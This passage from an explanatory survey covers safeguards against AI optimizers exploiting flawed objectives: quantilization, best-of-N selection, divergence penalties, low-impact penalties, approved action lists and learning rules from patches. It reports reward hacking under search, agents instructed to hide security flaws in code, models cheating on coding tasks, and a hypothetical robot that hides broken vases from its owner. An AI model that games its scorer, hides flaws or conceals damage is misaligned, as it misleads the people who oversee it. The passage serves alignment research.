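Developers have only a model trained to imitate the trusted distribution. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that this is a serious weakness. An imitator that has never seen a strange action can't rule out that the person would take it, so it gives the action some probability. If that probability is 1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take the action every time. The system then avoids an action only if it is certain the person would never take it, although it should avoid any action the person might never take. The paper describes an imitator that follows this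 stricter rule and asks for human help when it is unsure, but computing what it would do is intractable.

### Tests of weaker selection

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested quantilization in a small grid. Some tiles were worth 0.9, and one faulty tile had a reported reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. An ordinary learning program spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. A quantilizing program got about as much reported reward and much more true reward, although its results varied more between runs.

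Training a large model to quantilize is still an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of the research group Forethought. But developers already use a similar method, best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces N random candidates and a scorer picks the highest-scoring one. An action with probability D(a) turns up among N candidates with probability at most N × D(a), so picking the best of 10 has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

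Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested best-of-N steering on a simulated robot arm with 60 task settings. The scorer was a second simulator with deliberate errors. Going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of runs that finished the task safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, averaged over three kinds of error. With an accurate scorer, the share rose to 49.8%. More search did harm in some cases, which they chose because the effect was strong. When the robot had to place a banana, it broke a safety rule in 40% of runs with 5 candidates and 80% with 50, though each figure comes from only ten runs.

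They then softened the choice among 75 candidates, so that the robot picked at random but favored high scores. Moderate softening raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the scorer's simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. When the scorer misjudged where objects were, softening raised safe completion from 44.5% to 45.8% at best. No single amount of softening was best for every error, so a developer who does not know what is wrong with the scorer will not know how much to use.

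Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, made a scorer wrong on only the top 5% of 60,000 responses from a language model. A random response falls in that group 5% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 50 falls in it about 92% of the time. With about 50 or more candidates, softening the preference for high scores by the best amount raised average true quality by roughly 10% over always picking the top score. Their method for finding that amount needs a sample of true ratings, for example from a judge that is too expensive to use on every answer.

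Developers can also penalize a model during training for moving away from a base model. The usual penalty, KL divergence, grows slowly. If a model always takes an action that the base model takes one time in a million, the divergence is only about 13.8. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a penalty based on the square root of chi-squared divergence. That square root is about 1,000 in the same case. In traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and language-model training, penalizing changes in the situations a model reaches gave better results on the true objective than penalizing changes in its actions alone.

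Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, proved how much such a model must improve on the base. Let r be the correlation between U and V in the base model's behavior, m the rise in U, and χ² the chi-squared divergence. Measured in standard deviations, the gain in V is at least

rm − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

With r = 0.8 and m = 1, a divergence of 1.25 guarantees a gain of 0.5, while a divergence of 5 allows a loss of 0.4 for the same rise in U. The result holds only if everything the new model does is something the base model sometimes does, because the correlation gives no information about behavior the base model never shows.

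None of this helps if U is badly wrong about options close to the base. In a constructed example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a system with a small budget of allowed changes still reached a score of 0.87, while its true reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04.

### Penalizing side effects

A low-impact penalty lowers the score of plans that change the world a lot. Many cases of edge instantiation depend on the premise that the system can sacrifice variables omitted from its objective without lowering its score, and the penalty removes that premise. The designer doesn't have to name those variables as long as the penalty covers most large changes.

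The best-known version is Turner's attainable utility preservation, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes and builds on. The designer picks several auxiliary goals. For each one, the system estimates how well it could pursue that goal after taking an action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by the sum of the estimates for doing nothing and multiplied by a weight λ.

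Suppose the cauldron-filling machine could score 10 on each of three auxiliary goals after doing nothing. Pouring four buckets lowers one of these scores to 9, a total change of 1 against a baseline of 30. Building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron raises one score to 40 and lowers another to 2, a total change of 38 against the same baseline. If λ is 0.01, the four buckets score 0.9990 − 0.0003 = 0.9987 and the helpers score 0.9999 − 0.0127 = 0.9872, so the machine pours four buckets and stops. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so acquiring power also lowers the machine's score.

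Yudkowsky pointed out that some absurd solutions have so little causal effect that a low-impact penalty does not stop them. If the goal is to produce one smile, making a single molecular picture of a face may disturb the world less than cheering somebody up. The 60-atom molecules described earlier were extreme without affecting anything outside a computer. A strong penalty could also rule out a cure for a common disease, because the cure would have an enormous impact. The penalty is itself a measurement, so a maximizer may find harm that the auxiliary goals do not register, and the designers would then have to start patching the penalty.

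Overman and Bayati kept the form of the penalty but replaced the auxiliary goals with ratings from weaker models. They used text adventure games in which human annotations record violations such as theft and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same actions for qualities such as harm and honesty. The penalty measured how far the overseers' ratings of an action differed from their ratings of the safest available one. After each step, the program raised the penalty's weight, λ, if the agent had committed an avoidable violation and otherwise lowered it a little, so that violations settled near a target rate.

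With a target of 15% in one game, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent earned about as much reward as before (55.5 compared with 54.0). Always taking the safest action would have earned 35.0. Oversight reduced performance more in a coding test where the researchers told an agent, half the time, to hide a security flaw in its most thorough solution. Without oversight, the agent solved 29.0% of the tasks and delivered flawed code in 55.0%. With a target of 5%, it delivered flawed code in 5.0% and solved 14.3%, not much better than the 12.0% from always using the least thorough solution.

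These overseers rated how suspicious or unethical an action looked rather than its impact, so the experiments are better evidence about the form of the penalty than about attainable utility. The program also has to observe violations before it becomes more cautious. Overman and Bayati warn that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a direct penalty for one side effect, damage to an absent team's work. Language-model agents asked one another for favors, some of which risked this damage. The penalty cut the share of risky favors that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but agents also granted fewer favors (70.5%, down from 77.5%). Automatic reports of errors from earlier edits seemed to help agents keep granting favors in safer ways.

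### Approved lists

A designer can forbid everything except what they have approved. Arbital recommends this over searching all conceivable plans minus a list of bad ones. It keeps the reachable options, Π_M, inside the considered options, Π_N, so the system cannot choose something nobody thought of. It also addresses the nearest unblocked strategy, because options similar to a bad one are already forbidden unless the designer approved them.

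An approved option can still be extreme. Dantzig's data on more than 500 foods in effect approved the foods but not the amounts, and the computer's solution included 200 bouillon cubes. Approving each action in a plan is also a much weaker safeguard than approving the whole plan. Twenty approved actions can form about 10 trillion sequences of ten, and nobody has considered them all, so one of them can still be an unforeseen maximum.

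Because no one can list every acceptable plan, Arbital suggests conservative concepts, which are learned categories with narrow boundaries around known good examples. A machine with a conservative concept of a smile would count only things that closely resemble the smiles it learned from, so it would exclude molecular faces. It might also exclude a real smile on an unusual face, but widening the boundary lets some of the strange cases back in.

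How much usefulness an approved list loses depends on how much better the unlisted options are, so such lists fit jobs that people already know how to do well. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best of 20 randomly chosen approved options scores about 0.95 on average, so the list loses little. But a list of refinements to the laser method would have excluded the polynomial method for multiplying matrices, and with it the whole improvement.

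Software for AI agents restricts actions through permissions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, a system that gives each use of a tool only the access it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A common standard for connecting models to tools also lets providers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are advisory. Isolating the verifier in the Terminal Bench experiments was a similar restriction, and the attacks that still succeeded worked through permitted output.

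An automatic approval check can make mistakes, and a wider search finds more of them. Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that let a robot choose only among actions the scorer predicted to be safe. When the predicted positions of objects contained errors, the robot chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with 5 candidate actions and in 161 with 75.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

In Armstrong's example, a cleaning robot breaks a blue vase after its owner bans breaking white ones, and the owner goes on to add bans for red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and black vases with enamel. Armstrong proposed that the robot should treat these bans as examples and work out what they have in common. If it learned not to break vases, or better still not to damage people's belongings, the owner could stop adding bans.

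Even the first patch requires some learning, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any room and any light. The harder step is to generalize from breaking vases to harms that look nothing like it. Armstrong hoped that a system given enough varied patches could work out that it must not imprison small children. One reader objected that nobody would patch a capable system so narrowly, since a child whose grandfather shouts about a broken white vase does not conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed. Armstrong replied that he used the colors to illustrate the point.

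He himself worried that the system would learn to manipulate people instead. The owner adds a patch only after seeing something broken and objecting to it. "Don't break things" is consistent with those objections, but so is "don't let the owner find out", and a robot following the second rule could sweep the pieces under a rug. More patches of the same kind cannot distinguish between the two rules. The owner would need cases where the rules differ, such as damage that the robot thinks it has hidden but the owner discovers by other means.

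If the system learns the right rule from a patch, similar bad options are no longer left open, which removes the premise of the nearest unblocked strategy argument. The first bad option of each new kind can still come as a surprise, because the system has no patch to learn from yet. Extreme solutions also remain possible wherever the learned rule doesn't protect a variable the objective omits.

The approach is more practical now than when Armstrong described it, because language models already understand general rules in words. In the experiments on impossible coding tasks, an instruction that ruled out the purpose behind the cheats worked far better on short problems than on large projects. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) instead changed the training, using the model's internal representations. In a setting that encouraged cheating, the most effective version lowered the cheating rate of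 Alibaba's Qwen3-4B from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised its score on a set of coding problems from 11.5 to 20.1. The model may have learned something general about cheating, but to find out, researchers would have to measure how often it uses exploits unlike any in its training.

Bans may also fail to teach a system what to do instead. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained agents learned to ask which contact the user meant when a new task left it unclear. The paper links this to earlier evidence that agents need positive examples to learn when to ask.

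### Objectives that leave nothing out

An objective with full coverage includes everything people care about, so U matches V. The highest-scoring option would then also be the best one, as it would be for a value simple enough to write out in full, and this answers all three arguments. Arbital adds that a single instruction to achieve a goal without doing anything of low value would replace the series of patches.

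An objective that includes every value must also weight them correctly. On the recommendation website described earlier, a maximizer achieves a V of 20 with the correct weights on all four attributes. V falls to 19.4 if the designer gives well-being half its proper weight, and to 17.3 if the designer omits it. Errors in the weights are more dangerous when the best option is at a corner. The workshop that earns 3 per hour from product A and 2 from product B should spend all its time on A. If the objective overrates B at 3.1, the workshop spends all 10 hours on B, and earnings fall from 30 to 20.

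According to Arbital, examples labeled by people probably could not pin down such an objective. If value depends on 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion combinations, and a million labeled examples cover at most 0.1% of them. How bad this is depends on how the features interact. If each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, 31 well-chosen examples with exact scores determine the whole objective. But if any combination can have any value, the examples give no information about the other combinations. The lower bound by Marklund and colleagues is so demanding partly because it assumes the second case. Human values presumably lie somewhere between the two.

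Predictions also have to be accurate. Khattar and colleagues' robot already had an objective that covered both progress and safety, and they tried refitting the weights to allow for the scorer's errors. Safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9% when the simulated arm responded too strongly, and the results got worse when it responded too weakly.

Arbital suggests reducing the problem by limiting the scope of a system's tasks. The objective then has to cover only the values that the task could affect, and the search can be narrower. Limited scope also makes the other safeguards easier to use, since a designer can approve more of the useful plans for a small task and has less reason to seek the maximum.

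The table shows what each safeguard does if it works as intended:

| Safeguard | Unforeseen maximum | Edge instantiation | Nearest unblocked strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Unlikely if people rarely choose the option, but common bad options remain | Weaker, unless q is tiny | Weaker if the similar options are also rare |
| Low-impact penalty | Remains for options with small effects | Prevented for extremes with large effects that the penalty registers | Remains, and can also get around the penalty itself |
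| Approved list | Prevented if the list contains whole plans | Remains if an approved plan is extreme | Prevented, because unlisted neighbors are already forbidden |
| Learning the rule behind patches | Remains for kinds of harm that the rule does not cover | Remains for variables that the rule does not protect | Prevented if the system learns the intended rule |
| Full coverage | Harmless, because a higher score means a better result | Harmless, because the score counts every sacrifice | Does not arise, because there is nothing to patch |
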